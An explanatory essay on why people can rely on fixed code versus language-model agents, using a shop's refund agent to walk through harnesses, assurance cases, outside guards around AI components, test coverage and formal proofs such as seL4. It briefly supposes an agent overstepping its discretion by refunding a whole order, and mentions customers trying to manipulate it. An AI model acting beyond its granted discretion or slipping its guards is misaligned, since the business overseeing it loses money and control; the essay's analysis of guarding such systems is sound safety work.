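# Trust in software that decides at runtime, compared with trust in fixed code

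## Fixed programs and systems that choose their own steps

In most software, programmers write every step the program can take, and the conditions for taking it, before anyone runs it. Such software is fixed code. In a growing share of software, a trained component, usually a language model, chooses the next step at runtime, meaning while the program is running. People now trust both kinds with money, messages and company records, but some of the reasons for relying on fixed code do not apply to software that decides at runtime.

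An online shop's programmers could write a routine to handle refunds. A customer enters an order number, and the routine looks up the order. If no such order exists, it emails a refusal. If the goods arrived more than 30 days ago, it emails a different refusal. If the price was above $100, it puts the case in a queue for an employee. Otherwise it refunds the money and emails a confirmation. Each "if" is a branch, a point where a condition determines what the program does next, and the sequence of steps the program takes in one run is its execution path. Three branches in a row give this routine exactly four paths, few enough to list in full.

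Most real programs have far more paths than that, because they contain loops. A routine that refunds an order item by item has a different path for each possible number of items, without limit. But the author wrote the body of the loop and the condition for leaving it, so a reviewer can reason about all the repetitions at once.

### Language models, tool calls and harnesses

A language model is a program trained on a great deal of text to predict how a text goes on. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Be Query Optimizer for Relational Databases?*, write the probability of an output y of T tokens, given an input x, as a product:

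p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

The model computes probabilities for each token from the input and every token already produced, and the software around it usually picks the token partly at random. Those probabilities depend on billions of numbers set during training, none of which is a line of code such as "if the goods arrived more than 30 days ago".

A language model on its own only produces text. To let it act, developers describe functions, called tools, in its input. The model can then request a tool by writing its name and the details in an agreed format, such as "issue a refund, order 4417, $62". This request is a tool call. Ordinary code, called the harness, reads the request, runs the function and puts the result into the model's next input. A model that works towards a goal by making tool calls in a loop is an agent.

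*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes one such loop. The harness loads the instructions and tools, assembles the conversation so far and queries the model. If the model outputs a tool call, the harness runs it and collects the result. It then condenses the accumulated text if it has grown past a set size, and repeats the loop. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer instead of another tool call, so the programmers have not fixed even the number of steps.

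Definitions of an agent harness differ in a way that affects trust. De Macedo's *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) requires a harness to have a loop, an interface to tools, active management of what the model sees, and at least one control that works whether or not the model obeys. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, requires only that the code process inputs, orchestrate tool calls and return results. The broader definition is safer for judging trust, because de Macedo's implies that every harness has an independent control, when that needs to be checked in each case.

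Suppose the shop replaces its routine with an agent that has tools to look up orders, issue refunds and send email. A customer writes that the kettle arrived cracked. The agent might look up the orders, find two kettles and email back to ask which one, or it might refund the more recent kettle straight away. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* gives an everyday example. If a user asks whether to bring an umbrella, an agent with a weather tool may call it, answer from general knowledge, or first ask where the user is.

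### Degrees of openness

Several designs fall between the four-path routine and the free agent, with a model making some of the choices. NVIDIA's *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security*, a guide to analysing attacks on such systems, sorts them into four levels. At level 0, one request leads to one model call, as when the shop has a model draft a reply. Level 1 is a fixed chain of calls. The shop might have one call translate the customer's message and a second extract the order number, always in that order, regardless of what the message says or the first call returns.

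At level 2, a model chooses at points that the programmers fixed beforehand. It might label each message as a refund, an exchange or a complaint, with each label leading to its own prepared path. Nobody knows which path a message will take until it arrives, but a reviewer can list all the paths. At level 3, the free loop, the model decides whether, when and how to call tools and when to hand control back to the user. It may also revise its plan.

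The list grows quickly at level 3. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's plan as a finite sequence of actions drawn from its set of tools. With the shop's three tools, a plan of ten calls can take 3¹⁰ = 59,049 forms, not counting the possible amounts, order numbers and email texts. The loop, to which NVIDIA attributes this growth, seems to be only part of the explanation, because the item-by-item refund routine also loops and a reviewer can still follow it. In the agent's loop, the model determines what happens in each round and when to stop, and no line of code states the rule it follows.

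Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide from December 2024, instead divides systems into two kinds. In workflows, models and tools run through "predefined code paths"; in agents, the model directs its own process and its use of tools. Anthropic's "prompt chaining" corresponds roughly to NVIDIA's level 1 and its "routing" to level 2, but the two schemes differ on intermediate designs. Anthropic's workflows include designs in which one model drafts and another criticises in a loop, which NVIDIA's level 2 doesn't allow. They also include designs in which a central model splits a task into subtasks that nobody defined beforehand, and such subtasks are a good part of what makes level 3 hard to review. Openness is a matter of degree, and a product can be more open in some respects than in others.

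According to NVIDIA, most of the risk comes from a system's tools, so more freedom to choose steps does not by itself make the system more dangerous. A free loop that can do nothing sensitive may be fairly safe if somebody checks its output before use. NVIDIA's list of sensitive actions includes making purchases and sending email. The refund agent combines a free loop with two sensitive tools.

### Runtime choices that preserve the answer

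Software chose its own steps at runtime long before language models. A query in the database language SQL describes the rows wanted but not how to find them. If the shop asks for every customer who returned something in March, the database must match a table of returns with a table of customers. It can scan the customer table once for every return, sort both tables and read them side by side, or load one into a lookup table and check each row of the other against it.

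A component called the query optimiser chooses the plan. *Planner/Optimizer*, a chapter in the manual for the widely used database PostgreSQL, explains that the optimiser compares the possible plans where it can and picks the one it estimates will run fastest. For queries that join very many tables, it uses a less thorough search. The shop's staff do not know which plan will run tonight, and they have little reason to care, because every plan "will produce the same set of results".

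This can hold even when a trained model does the choosing. *LQRS* (2025) describes a learned optimiser that revises the plan while the query is running. Tan and colleagues trained a language model to write whole plans, and required each plan to be consistent with the meaning of the query. If a plan meets that requirement, a poor choice only makes the query slower. Average running time improved by 5.6%, 8.6% and 68.7% on three sets of queries, compared with PostgreSQL's own optimiser.

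Just-in-time compilers work under the same rule. They translate parts of a program into faster machine code while the program runs, and they gamble as they do it. Yi, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Finding JIT Compiler Performance Bugs*, give the example of a function that adds two values and has so far received nothing but small whole numbers. The compiler produces a version that can add only small whole numbers, with a guard in front. When a call arrives that joins "Hello " to "world", the guard fails and execution drops back to the slower general code. The gamble pays if

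p × G > (1 − p) × D

where p is the probability that the guess holds, G the time saved when it does, and D the time lost in falling back. Only time appears in the formula. If the compiled code ever gives a different result from the original, the compiler has a bug.

Optimisers sometimes break the rule, but testers can detect when they do. Rigger and Su (2020), in *Detecting Optimization Bugs in Database Engines via Non-Optimizing Reference Engine Construction*, rewrote queries so that the database had to test the condition on every row, which left the optimiser little to do. They then compared the number of matches with the original query's. In five months they found 159 previously unknown bugs in four widely used databases, 51 of them optimiser bugs that gave wrong results. In one case, a search for values starting with a minus sign skipped the only matching row. The testers did not need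 to know the right answer to any query, because a difference between the two counts was enough to reveal a bug.

The rule needs careful wording because SQL sometimes permits more than one answer to a query. *Logos* (2026), on proving that rewritten queries keep their meaning, points out that this can happen when a query asks for the top few rows and there is a tie at the cutoff. An optimiser must produce one of the permitted answers.

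A more serious problem occurs when a query depends on a model's judgement. In *When Plans Change Answers*, Kim (2026) imagines a retailer that wants to find every order for a product with a review reporting a battery fire. A model gives each review a probability of being such a report. If the database judges each review separately and accepts those at 0.5 or above, all plans still return the same orders. But plans can return different orders if the system sets its cut-off based on the batch of reviews it is processing.

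Kim's counterexample has 90 reviews of niche products, each with a 0.98 probability of being right and one order, and 10 reviews of popular products, each with a 0.80 probability and 100 orders. The system accepts as many items as it can while keeping their average probability at or above 95%, and it sends the rest to a stronger model, which Kim assumes to be perfect. If the system filters the reviews before attaching the orders, the average is 0.962, so every review passes, but only 81.5% of the final orders are expected to be right. If it attaches the orders first, popular products make up 1,000 of the 1,090 rows and the average falls below 95%. The doubtful rows then go to the stronger model, and 99.8% of the final orders are expected to be right. In an ordinary database, both plans would return the same result. The example proves that the results can differ here, but Kim built it by hand,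 so it can't be used to estimate how often they do.

A runtime choice between equivalent alternatives is easy to accept, whatever makes the choice. But the refund agent chooses between paying, refusing and asking a question, which leave the shop and the customer in different positions, and there is no unoptimised version of the conversation to compare these outcomes with.

### What a reviewer can know before the first run

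Suppose the shop asks someone to review both systems before they go live.

| Question | Hand-written routine | Agent with three tools |
|---|---|---|
| Which sequences of steps can occur? | Four, all listed | Any sequence of tool calls, up to whatever step limit the harness sets |
| Can a refund go out before anything looks up the order? | No | Yes, unless the refund tool's code prevents it |
| How large can a single refund be? | $100 | Whatever the refund tool accepts |
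| What will the emails say? | One of three fixed texts | Unknown |
| What happens to an unusual request? | One of the same four paths | Unknown; possibly something better than the routine could offer |

The left column has gaps too. A reviewer can't learn from reading the routine which path tomorrow's customers will take, or whether 30 days is a sensible limit. The last row shows why shops consider agents. The routine has no path for a customer whose parcel came with half the order missing. Anthropic recommends agents for open-ended problems like this, where nobody can write out the path in advance, and adds that whoever uses one "must have some level of trust in its decision-making".

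A reviewer can still read much of the agent, including the harness, the code of each tool and the instructions given to the model. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) gives the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. When a user asks it to rework a function, ordinary code checks that the files are inside the permitted project, determines whether a change needs the user's approval, and writes a log afterwards. These steps are as predictable as any other fixed code.

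The reviewer can therefore be much more certain that the shop's $100 limit will hold if it is in the refund tool's code than if it is only in the model's instructions. The code prevents any single call from paying more than $100, although five calls could still pay $500 unless the code also keeps a running total. With instructions alone, the model will receive the limit but may not follow it.

### Trust models

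A trust model is a statement of which parts of a system somebody relies on, for what, and on what evidence. Accounts of justified trust deal with how good that evidence has to be. The word "trusted" can mislead because security engineers call a component trusted if its failure could break the system's rules, even if nobody has good reason to think it won't fail.

*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software written by AI coding agents and checked by a program that proves properties of code. The paper explicitly lists assumptions that the proofs cannot establish. The specification, which an agent wrote and a human reviewed, must match the published standard. The source of random numbers and the network code, which the prover cannot check, must work. The unverified compiler must translate the proved code correctly.

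Trust in a single system can also rest on different evidence for different parts. *Defense-in-Depth Runtime Safety in Move* (2026) describes how the Aptos blockchain runs programs that anyone may publish. Aptos inspects each program before running it and checks it again during the run. It skips the runtime checks for modules of its own framework, because these always come from source code that has passed the compiler's extensive checks.

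With the refund routine, the shop relies on the routine to pay only eligible customers, which it has checked by reading and testing the code, and on the order database, the payment service and the compiler to work as usual. With the agent, the shop relies on the harness and the tools instead of the routine, and also on the model. How much it relies on the model depends on the refund tool. If the tool checks the order's age and price, and whether the shop has already refunded it, the model only has to work out what the customer wants and write a decent email. Its mistakes will then lose the shop some goodwill and occasionally lead to a refund for an eligible customer who had only asked a question. If the tool pays whatever a call requests, the shop relies on the model to protect its money, and it needs evidence about the model that it can't get by reading the harness.

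## What justifies relying on a system

The shop will rely on whichever refund system it installs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* explains that, in the philosopher Richard Holton's account, relying on something to happen means planning on it, which people can do while they still have doubts. The shop budgets on the assumption that refunds go to customers who qualify. It doesn't have to be certain of this, but its evidence must be strong enough to justify putting that much money at risk.

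### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

Trust between people seems to involve something more than reliance, and philosophers disagree about what. Baier began the modern debate in 1986 with *Trust and Antitrust*, which argued that trust also requires dependence on another person's goodwill. As a first approximation, she described trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". Kant's neighbours merely relied on his regular habits to tell the time. If he had slept in one day, he would have disappointed them but not let them down, because they were not counting on his concern for them.

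People can keep relying on others after they stop trusting them. After somebody poisons food on a shop's shelves, customers who have nowhere else to buy food count on the new security guards or on the owner's interest in profit.

Baier also noticed that trust usually involves giving someone discretion. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple because she thinks it would look better has acted in an untrustworthy way, even if she meant well. This idea applies to software more easily than the idea of goodwill does. An agent dealing with one cracked kettle might refund the customer's whole order, whereas the four-path routine has no discretion to overstep.

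Later philosophers mostly kept the distinction between trust and reliance but based it on something other than goodwill. Katherine Hawley based it on commitment. In her example, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, a colleague regularly brings too much lunch and someone else eats the leftovers. That person relies on the colleague but has no reason to feel betrayed when there are no leftovers, because the colleague never committed to bringing any. Karen Jones held in 1996 that people can rely on machinery, but "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted". Her wording allows for artificial agents, though she also required anything trusted to have a will.

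In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen argues that people can trust objects as well as agents. Climbers trust a rope when they put its reliability out of mind, and they feel something sharper than disappointment when it fails. Trust in the manufacturer doesn't fully explain this, because a climber with an old rope has to decide whether that rope will still hold after so much use.

Nguyen's account describes well how people treat a calendar app or a search engine. It also shows that people can have this attitude without good evidence. Israelsen and Ahmed (2018), in *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, separate "hard" assurances, which are structured evidence that a system meets its specification, from "soft" ones, which are features meant to raise or lower a user's trust. A confident, friendly email from the refund agent is at most a soft assurance.

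Trust is an attitude, while trustworthiness is a property of the person or thing trusted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore calls trust justified if it rests on good evidence, and well-grounded if its target is trustworthy. A shop that tested its agent carefully was justified in relying on it even if it then lost money, whereas a shop that tested nothing was not justified even if it lost nothing. This judgment doesn't depend on whether a language model can betray anyone.

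### "Trusted" in computer security

For decades, security engineers have called components "trusted" without meaning it as praise. *Why Trust is Bad for Security* (Gollmann, 2006) traces this usage to documents such as the US Department of Defense's 1985 evaluation criteria, which defined a "trusted computing base" as all the mechanisms responsible for enforcing a system's security policy. Gollmann writes that trusted components "are those that can hurt you". Engineers in the 1980s called a component trustworthy if it came with evidence that it would not do harm.

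Later usage blurred the difference. Programmers came to call code trusted when it ran with many privileges. This fits the old meaning, but a reader could easily take it as praise. Gollmann recommends that researchers avoid the word where they can. The public will understand a "trusted" computer in the ordinary sense of the word, so a precise technical definition does not help.

Singer and Bishop (2020), in *Trust-Based Security; Or, Trust Considered Harmful*, say that Anna trusts Bill if she relies on him and cannot, or chooses not to, monitor or control whether and how he meets her expectations. Trust therefore creates vulnerability. They propose replacing "trust" with "rely upon, and hence are vulnerable to attacks from", which makes the vulnerability explicit and sounds much less like a recommendation. For example, "the shop trusts its agent with refunds" becomes "the shop is vulnerable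 to its agent over refunds".

One of their examples is Heartbleed, a flaw in the widely used encryption software OpenSSL. One computer could send another a short text and its length, and the second computer would send the text back. The receiving software didn't check the stated length, so an attacker who overstated it also got back whatever lay next in memory, which could include private keys. The programmers had trusted the sender to give the correct length, probably without realizing they were trusting anyone.

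Singer and Bishop found substantial discussion of trust relationships in only one of eight common frameworks and standards for managing security risk. They recommend that analysts first list those relationships, then add monitoring and controls wherever the trust is unacceptable. Adding a control mostly shifts trust to the control itself. For example, a company that installs antivirus software because it doubts its other programs now has to trust the antivirus software.

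Singer and Bishop's central thesis, that trust relationships are the root of vulnerabilities, follows almost directly from how they define trust, so it is hard to count as a discovery. Their definition is still worth using. Baier also ties trust to vulnerability, but she thinks people need to accept a good deal of vulnerability to look after what they care about, whereas Singer and Bishop treat it as exposure that somebody should justify or reduce. Their attitude seems right for software, since a program gains nothing from being trusted.

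### An argument from missing understanding

One line of reasoning leads from these ideas to a sceptical conclusion about trained models:

1. Relying on a system is justified only if the evidence makes harmful failure rare enough for the stakes.
2. For critical systems, such evidence has required an understanding of the design.
3. Trained models do not permit that kind of understanding.
4. So, in critical work, people must place their reliance on something other than the model, or withhold it.

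This section draws mainly on *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, a technical report by Bloomfield and Rushby (2024, revised June 2025). They work in assurance, which means justifying, with evidence, a claim that harmful failures will be rare enough.

Aviation rules require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that none is expected in the whole operating life of an aircraft type. Bloomfield and Rushby put this at about one failure in a billion flight hours. For driverless cars, they think the target may depend on public tolerance as well as on a comparison with human drivers. Germany has about 3,200 road deaths a year, and a former head of Volkswagen said that even 320 caused by driverless cars would be a disaster. Bloomfield and Rushby's rough scale of assurance runs from weak (one failure in a thousand) through modest (one in a million) and strong (one in a billion)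 to exceptional (one in a trillion), which is for risks to human existence. They call these allocations speculative.

The refund agent belongs near the weak end. If the shop gets 20,000 refund requests a year, and one in a thousand ends in a wrong payment of at most $100, it loses at most $2,000 a year.

Testing alone cannot show that a system meets the strictest limits on failure rates. Supporting a claim of one failure in a billion hours would take about 115,000 years of running without a failure. Engineers therefore also rely on understanding the system. They examine its design and construction until they are confident that it contains few or no faults, and infer from this that failures will be rare. A feasible amount of testing then adds to that confidence.

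### Reliable processes that nobody can inspect

Philosophers of computer simulation have raised a serious objection to the premise about understanding. A large simulation performs far more steps than anyone can check, which Paul Humphreys named epistemic opacity. In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), Durán and Formanek argue that scientists may still trust the results if the simulation is a reliable process. Their view, computational reliabilism, adapts an older theory of knowledge in which a belief is justified if the process behind it usually yields true beliefs, even if the believer can't explain how. Durán later extended it to algorithms more broadly. He contrasts it with justification by transparency, which depends on what people can show about an algorithm's internal workings.

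Reliability in this sense requires more than a series of good results. Durán and Formanek name four sources of it: verification and validation, robustness analysis (checking whether the results survive changes in the assumptions), a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, and expert knowledge. Verification means checking that the program solves its equations correctly, so the equations must be known. Experts also judge a simulation partly by what they know of the physics. They can understand the principles of a weather model even though they can't follow its billions of steps.

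A language model has no such equations for a correct refund. The shop can still compare the agent's decisions with those of its employees, vary the wording of requests, and keep a record of results. So computational reliabilism offers grounds for relying on the agent, but weaker grounds than for relying on a simulation.

Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, finds no account of scientific instruments that deals with both opacity and agency when people depend on machines for knowledge. Some accounts, such as Durán and Formanek's, deal only with opacity, and others only with agency. A reliable record may justify believing an output without settling who is responsible for it.

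Doctors prescribe lithium for mania, although researchers still disagree about how it works. Danish psychiatrists tested it against a placebo in patients with mania in the early 1950s, and US regulators approved it for that use in 1970. Doctors monitor patients with regular blood tests because an effective dose is close to a toxic one.

Evidence from trials can justify relying on a drug as risky as lithium, even without an account of how it works. But medicine accepts rates of harm that would ground an airline, because the patient is already ill and the likely benefit makes a known risk worth taking. Lithium is also the same substance in every tablet, while a software company may replace the model behind an agent from one month to the next, so that the shop's record of the agent's performance is about a different model.

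The premise therefore holds for failure rates too low for any feasible record to demonstrate, but not as a general rule about reliance. Bloomfield and Rushby would probably agree, since they write that operating experience and statistical testing, together with a modest amount of analysis, can support a plausible case for systems of modest criticality. The sceptical argument applies fully to an agent that controls an aircraft or a hospital's drug pumps, and much less to one that issues refunds for kettles.

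### How much understanding is missing

Bloomfield and Rushby base the claim about trained models on how developers train them. Training adjusts a model's numbers until it performs well on examples. Developers hope it will then perform well on similar cases, but no strong method guarantees this. In their 2025 revision, Bloomfield and Rushby mention that researchers had begun to link learned concepts to clusters of artificial neurons, but judge this "still some way from the understanding required for assurance".

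Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, accepts that nobody fully understands large conventional systems either, and calls partial understanding the permanent condition of software security. He divides traditional understanding into knowing what a system's parts are, knowing what it does under given conditions, and knowing why a particular result occurred. The shop can know the parts of its refund agent and observe its behaviour, but when the agent refunds the wrong kettle, nobody can trace the decision to a faulty line of code and correct it. The agent can write a fluent explanation, but Dykstra warns that such explanations may not match the process that produced the decision.

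So trained models differ from fixed code in degree in most respects, and the difference is sharpest in how well engineers can identify the causes of a system's behavior. This matters for assurance because engineers argue that a failure can't happen by pointing to the mechanism that prevents it, and they can rarely name that mechanism for a trained model.

### Guarding the model or assuring it

If the evidence about a model is too weak for the stakes, developers can make the rest of the system carry the weight, or they can try to strengthen the evidence about the model. Bloomfield and Rushby call these the dependability perspective and the trustworthiness perspective. ("Trustworthiness" here names an engineering approach, not the property that philosophers discuss.)

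Under the dependability perspective, engineers minimise trust in the AI part. They assume that it will sometimes go wrong and surround it with simpler components, called guards, that check its behaviour and step in when necessary. Bloomfield and Rushby's example is a drone that is safe as long as it stays inside a set block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can detect that the drone is about to leave, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back. The safety claim doesn't depend on the AI pilot, so the pilot can be opaque. Engineers have long used similar methods to build critical systems around bought-in software of uncertain quality.

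Under the trustworthiness perspective, developers seek assurance for the AI part itself, through careful training, fine-tuning, internal guardrails and automated examination. Systems fall on a spectrum between this and the dependability perspective, depending on how much their safety arguments rely on the AI behaving well, and a purely dependability-based argument does not rely on it at all.

The argument for assuring the AI itself is that simple guards are not always enough. A guard for a driverless car can calculate whether a manoeuvre is safe only if it has the positions of other road users, which are difficult to determine without machine learning. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across the road. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software classified her in turn as a vehicle, as "other", as a bicycle and as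 unknown, and never correctly predicted her path. Even a perfect calculation of safe distances would not have helped, because it would have relied on wrong information about her.

A guard without AI could simply use emergency braking, but forward collisions are only one of many hazards, and abrupt stops create new ones. With better perception, a guard could detect danger earlier and respond more gently. Some research groups therefore propose listing the hazards, collecting training data that covers them, and training the perception system on that data. Bloomfield and Rushby welcome this as good practice but do not think it gives adequate assurance yet.

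They conclude that both perspectives are necessary. They envisage layers of guards. The first guards may use some AI and have guards of their own, and the last layer consists of conventional components that engineers can assure in the usual way.

Bloomfield and Rushby are blunter in their later position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025). They call the alignment of opaque models "an intractable problem" and urge developers to pursue the safe use of AI instead of safe AI. They argue that fine-tuning will always be imperfect because a language model has huge numbers of individually rare defects. This is a good reason to doubt that training can achieve a failure rate of one in a billion, but a weaker reason to give up on training, because they also acknowledge that correctness is hard to specify and check for general-purpose agents. An outside guard needs something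 definite to check, and where nobody can supply it, safety depends heavily on how well the model behaves unguarded.

The refund agent needs both checks in the refund tool to enforce the shop's rules and evidence that the model can tell whether a customer who writes "the second one was fine, it's the first that leaked" is asking for a refund, and for which kettle.

### The form of an assurance case

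Engineers set out the reasons for relying on a critical system in an assurance case, which consists of claims, evidence and an argument. The claims describe properties of the system or its surroundings, and the evidence consists of observations, measurements or experiments. Each step of the argument derives a broader claim from narrower ones or from evidence, and the last step establishes the main claim.

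For the shop, the top claim might be that fewer than one request in a thousand leads to a refund that breaks the shop's rules or that the customer did not ask for. Suppose the refund tool checks the rules itself.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What the shop relies on |
|---|---|---|
| The tool pays only for orders that are at most 30 days old and cost $100 or less | Code review and tests | Fixed code |
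| The tool never refunds the same order twice | Code review and tests | Fixed code |
| The order records are accurate | Audits against deliveries | Staff and the database |
| Fewer than one request in a thousand leads the agent to refund something the customer did not ask for | Employees' review of a random sample of conversations | The model |

If the first three claims hold, no refund can break the rules. The only failures left are refunds that follow the rules but are unwanted, and these are limited if the last claim also holds.

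Developers build such a case through a standard set of tasks. They first have to show that the requirements, if met, would make the system dependable. Bloomfield and Rushby then list three things to verify: that the specification fulfils the requirements, that the implementation fulfils the specification, and that anything in the implementation beyond the requirements does no unacceptable harm. The third check usually concerns unused functions in a software library. It becomes enormous with a general-purpose language model, because the shop needed only a system to handle refunds, but the model can also write malware and give medical advice.

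A strong case should also withstand objections, so reviewers look for facts that would defeat each step. Here they might object that the sampled conversations came from ordinary customers and reveal little about people who try to manipulate the agent, or ask who will redo the review when the model changes. Dykstra's six conditions for accountable understanding cover both concerns: explicit scope and assumptions, evidence that people can inspect independently of the AI, a responsible person for each claim, a visible list of unknowns, information that the relevant people can act on, and upkeep as the system changes. Meeting all six would not guarantee that a shop had enough evidence, but it would let the shop find out whether it did.

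It could then collect more evidence about the model, or change the system to rely less on it. If the refund tool showed the customer the item and the amount, and paid only after the customer pressed a button to confirm, this would prevent most unwanted refunds. The last row of the table would then depend mainly on fixed code.

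## Why fixed code can be trusted, and how far

Two claims in the shop's assurance case depend on code review and tests: that the refund tool pays only for eligible orders, and that it never refunds an order twice. A reviewer reads a few pages of code and runs perhaps a hundred tests, and the shop then relies on the tool for every refund it will ever handle.

Trusting fixed code can be reasonable because every step it runs appears in its text, and the programming language defines what each step does. If a rule holds at the start and no step can break it while it holds, the rule will hold however long the program runs. Reviewers can support such a claim in several ways, which differ greatly in how much effort they take and how much they establish.

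### Reading and type checking

The easiest method is to have someone other than the author read the code. A reader of the refund tool can find the line that compares the price with $100 and check that the code never pays a refund without running that line. Readers also notice mistakes that no automated tool checks for, such as a limit in dollars in a shop that charges in euros. But they get tired, and they tend to see what the author meant to write. Heartbleed, a missing length check in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for about two years even though anyone could read the code.

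A type checker is a program that checks code for one narrow kind of mistake. It gives each piece of data a type, such as an amount of money, a date or an order number, and rejects any operation that receives the wrong type. If a programmer passes the order number to the payment function where the amount belongs, the checker rejects the program, which prevents a refund of $4,417 for order 4417. The checker needs no test data, and its result applies to every run. But it can't catch a refund of $620 that should have been $62, because both are amounts of money.

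### Coverage in aircraft software

Tests show what software actually does, but only for the inputs that somebody tried, so engineers need a way to decide when they have tested enough. Aviation has an unusually detailed standard for aircraft software, DO-178C. *AC 20-115D*, a circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration, explains that the standard sets objectives, suggests activities for meeting them, and describes the evidence that would show they have been met. The standard has five levels, based on the worst effect that a software fault could have on the aircraft.

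Engineers write the tests from the requirements, then measure coverage, or how much of the code those tests exercised. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, lists what each level requires in its *DO-178C Guidance*.

| Level | What the tests must cover |
|---|---|
| E (no effect on safety) | Nothing |
| D | Every requirement |
| C | Also abnormal inputs, and every statement in the code |
| B | Also both outcomes of every decision |
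| A (most critical) | Also the separate effect of every condition within a decision; engineers must also check the compiled program against the source |

The condition requirement at Level A is called modified condition/decision coverage. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, explain it with a decision of the form "A or B". Suppose the refund tool withholds payment if the goods were delivered more than 30 days ago or the price is above $100. One test uses a $50 order delivered 40 days ago, and another uses a $50 order delivered 10 days ago. The decision is true once and false once, which is enough for Level B. But both tests would also pass if the programmer had forgotten the price limit. Level A requires a third test, such as a $200 order delivered 10 days ago, which differs from the second only in price and has a different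 outcome.

To meet the Level A rule, a decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests, whereas testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. Hayhurst and colleagues mention aircraft software with more than 36 conditions in a single decision. At 100 tests a second, testing every combination of 36 conditions would take nearly 22 years, but as few as 37 tests can meet the rule.

Coverage can also expose code that serves no requirement. If tests written from the requirements never reach some lines, a test or a requirement is missing, or the lines should not be there. But full coverage does not mean that the code is correct. *seL4*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, gives the example of a program that divides the smaller of two numbers by the larger. Testing it with 4 and 2, and with 8 and 16, runs every line and takes both branches, but neither test reveals that the program divides by zero when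 given −1 and 0.

DO-178C does not explain why meeting its objectives should make software safe enough. In *Explicate ’78*, Holloway and Graydon (2018) reconstructed the argument as an assurance case and found that the reasons linking evidence to conclusions were hard to discern. They also found that the case relies heavily on a separate safety process and on the requirements given to the software team. If those requirements are wrong, engineers can meet every coverage target and still build software that does the wrong thing.

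### One proof for a billion paths

The shop's original refund routine has three branches but only four paths, because each refusal or referral ends the run. If branches rejoin and do not depend on each other, every branch doubles the number of paths, so n branches give 2ⁿ. The item-by-item version has one such branch for each item in the order, which adds the item's price to the refund only if the customer sent it back. An order of 30 items has 2³⁰ possible paths, or just over a billion.

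A short proof can cover all of them. Suppose an order has n items with prices p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, none of them negative, and the customer paid the sum of these prices. The routine does the following:

1. Set the refund R to 0.
2. Go through the items in turn, and add an item's price to R if the customer returned it.
3. Pay R.

The claim to prove is that after the routine has dealt with k items,

0 ≤ R ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ

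A statement that stays true each time a loop repeats is called an invariant. This one holds at the start, when k is 0, because R and the sum of no prices are both 0. Suppose it holds after k items. For the next item, the routine either leaves R alone or adds pₖ₊₁. Since pₖ₊₁ is not negative, R is still at least 0 and at most p₁ + … + pₖ₊₁. The invariant therefore holds after every item. After the last one, R is at most the sum of all the prices, so the routine never refunds more than the customer paid.

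The proof requires checking two cases instead of a billion paths, and it works for orders of any length. But it holds only if its assumptions do, and a real shop could easily break the assumption that no price is negative. Suppose the shop records a $10 voucher as an item that costs −$10. A customer buys a $40 kettle and a $30 toaster with the voucher, pays $60, and returns both appliances. The routine adds $40 and $30, leaves out the voucher because it wasn't returned, and refunds $70.

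The proof also covers only one run. If the routine runs twice on the same order, it pays twice, unless it keeps a record of earlier refunds and the invariant takes that record into account. A routine that never paid anybody would also satisfy the invariant, so the shop needs a second proof that customers who qualify get their money.

### Rice's theorem

No tool can correctly determine, for every program, whether it could ever refund too much. The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that the same is true of any property of what a program computes, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it.

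Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program ever refunds too much. For any program P that makes no payments, we could write a new program that runs P and then, if P finishes, refunds a million dollars on a $60 order. The new program refunds too much exactly when P finishes, so the checker could tell whether P finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs, so no such checker can exist.

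This is less of a problem in practice than it sounds. The theorem rules out one procedure that is right about every program, but people can still prove things about a particular program, as with the item-by-item routine. Useful tools give something up. Type checkers reject some harmless programs, automatic provers sometimes return no answer, and interactive provers leave the difficult steps to people. A shop can also refuse to install any refund tool that its programmers can't prove safe, and ask for a simpler one. (Strictly, the theorem assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, but usually far too many to search.)

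### The proof of seL4

The best-known correctness proof for a working system is that of seL4, a small operating-system kernel. A kernel has full control of the hardware, so any bug in it can compromise the whole system. Klein and colleagues proved that seL4's C code always behaves as its abstract specification allows. The proof covers about 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C, but not its 600 lines of assembly code.

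The proof connects the C code to the abstract specification in two steps, through an intermediate version that describes how the kernel works in more detail than the specification does. Each step shows that the less detailed version permits everything the more detailed version does. For example, the abstract specification lets the scheduler either pick any program that is ready to run or stay idle. The intermediate version picks by priority, and the C code does the same with efficient data structures. Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant, checked every step of the proof.

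If the assumptions hold, the kernel cannot crash, get stuck in an endless operation, or write beyond the end of a block of memory. The mathematical model allows the programs running on the kernel to do anything, so the result also covers faulty and malicious programs. This matters for agents because it shows that people can prove things about fixed code without predicting what the programs it must restrain will do.

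The proof took about 20 person-years, 11 of them specific to seL4 and the rest mostly on tools and methods that other projects could use. Designing and writing the kernel had taken about 2.5 person-years. The first step of the proof led to some 500 changes in the two specifications, about half of them because of bugs in the design. The second step uncovered 160 bugs in the C code. Testing, early use and automatic analysis had found only 16 of these.

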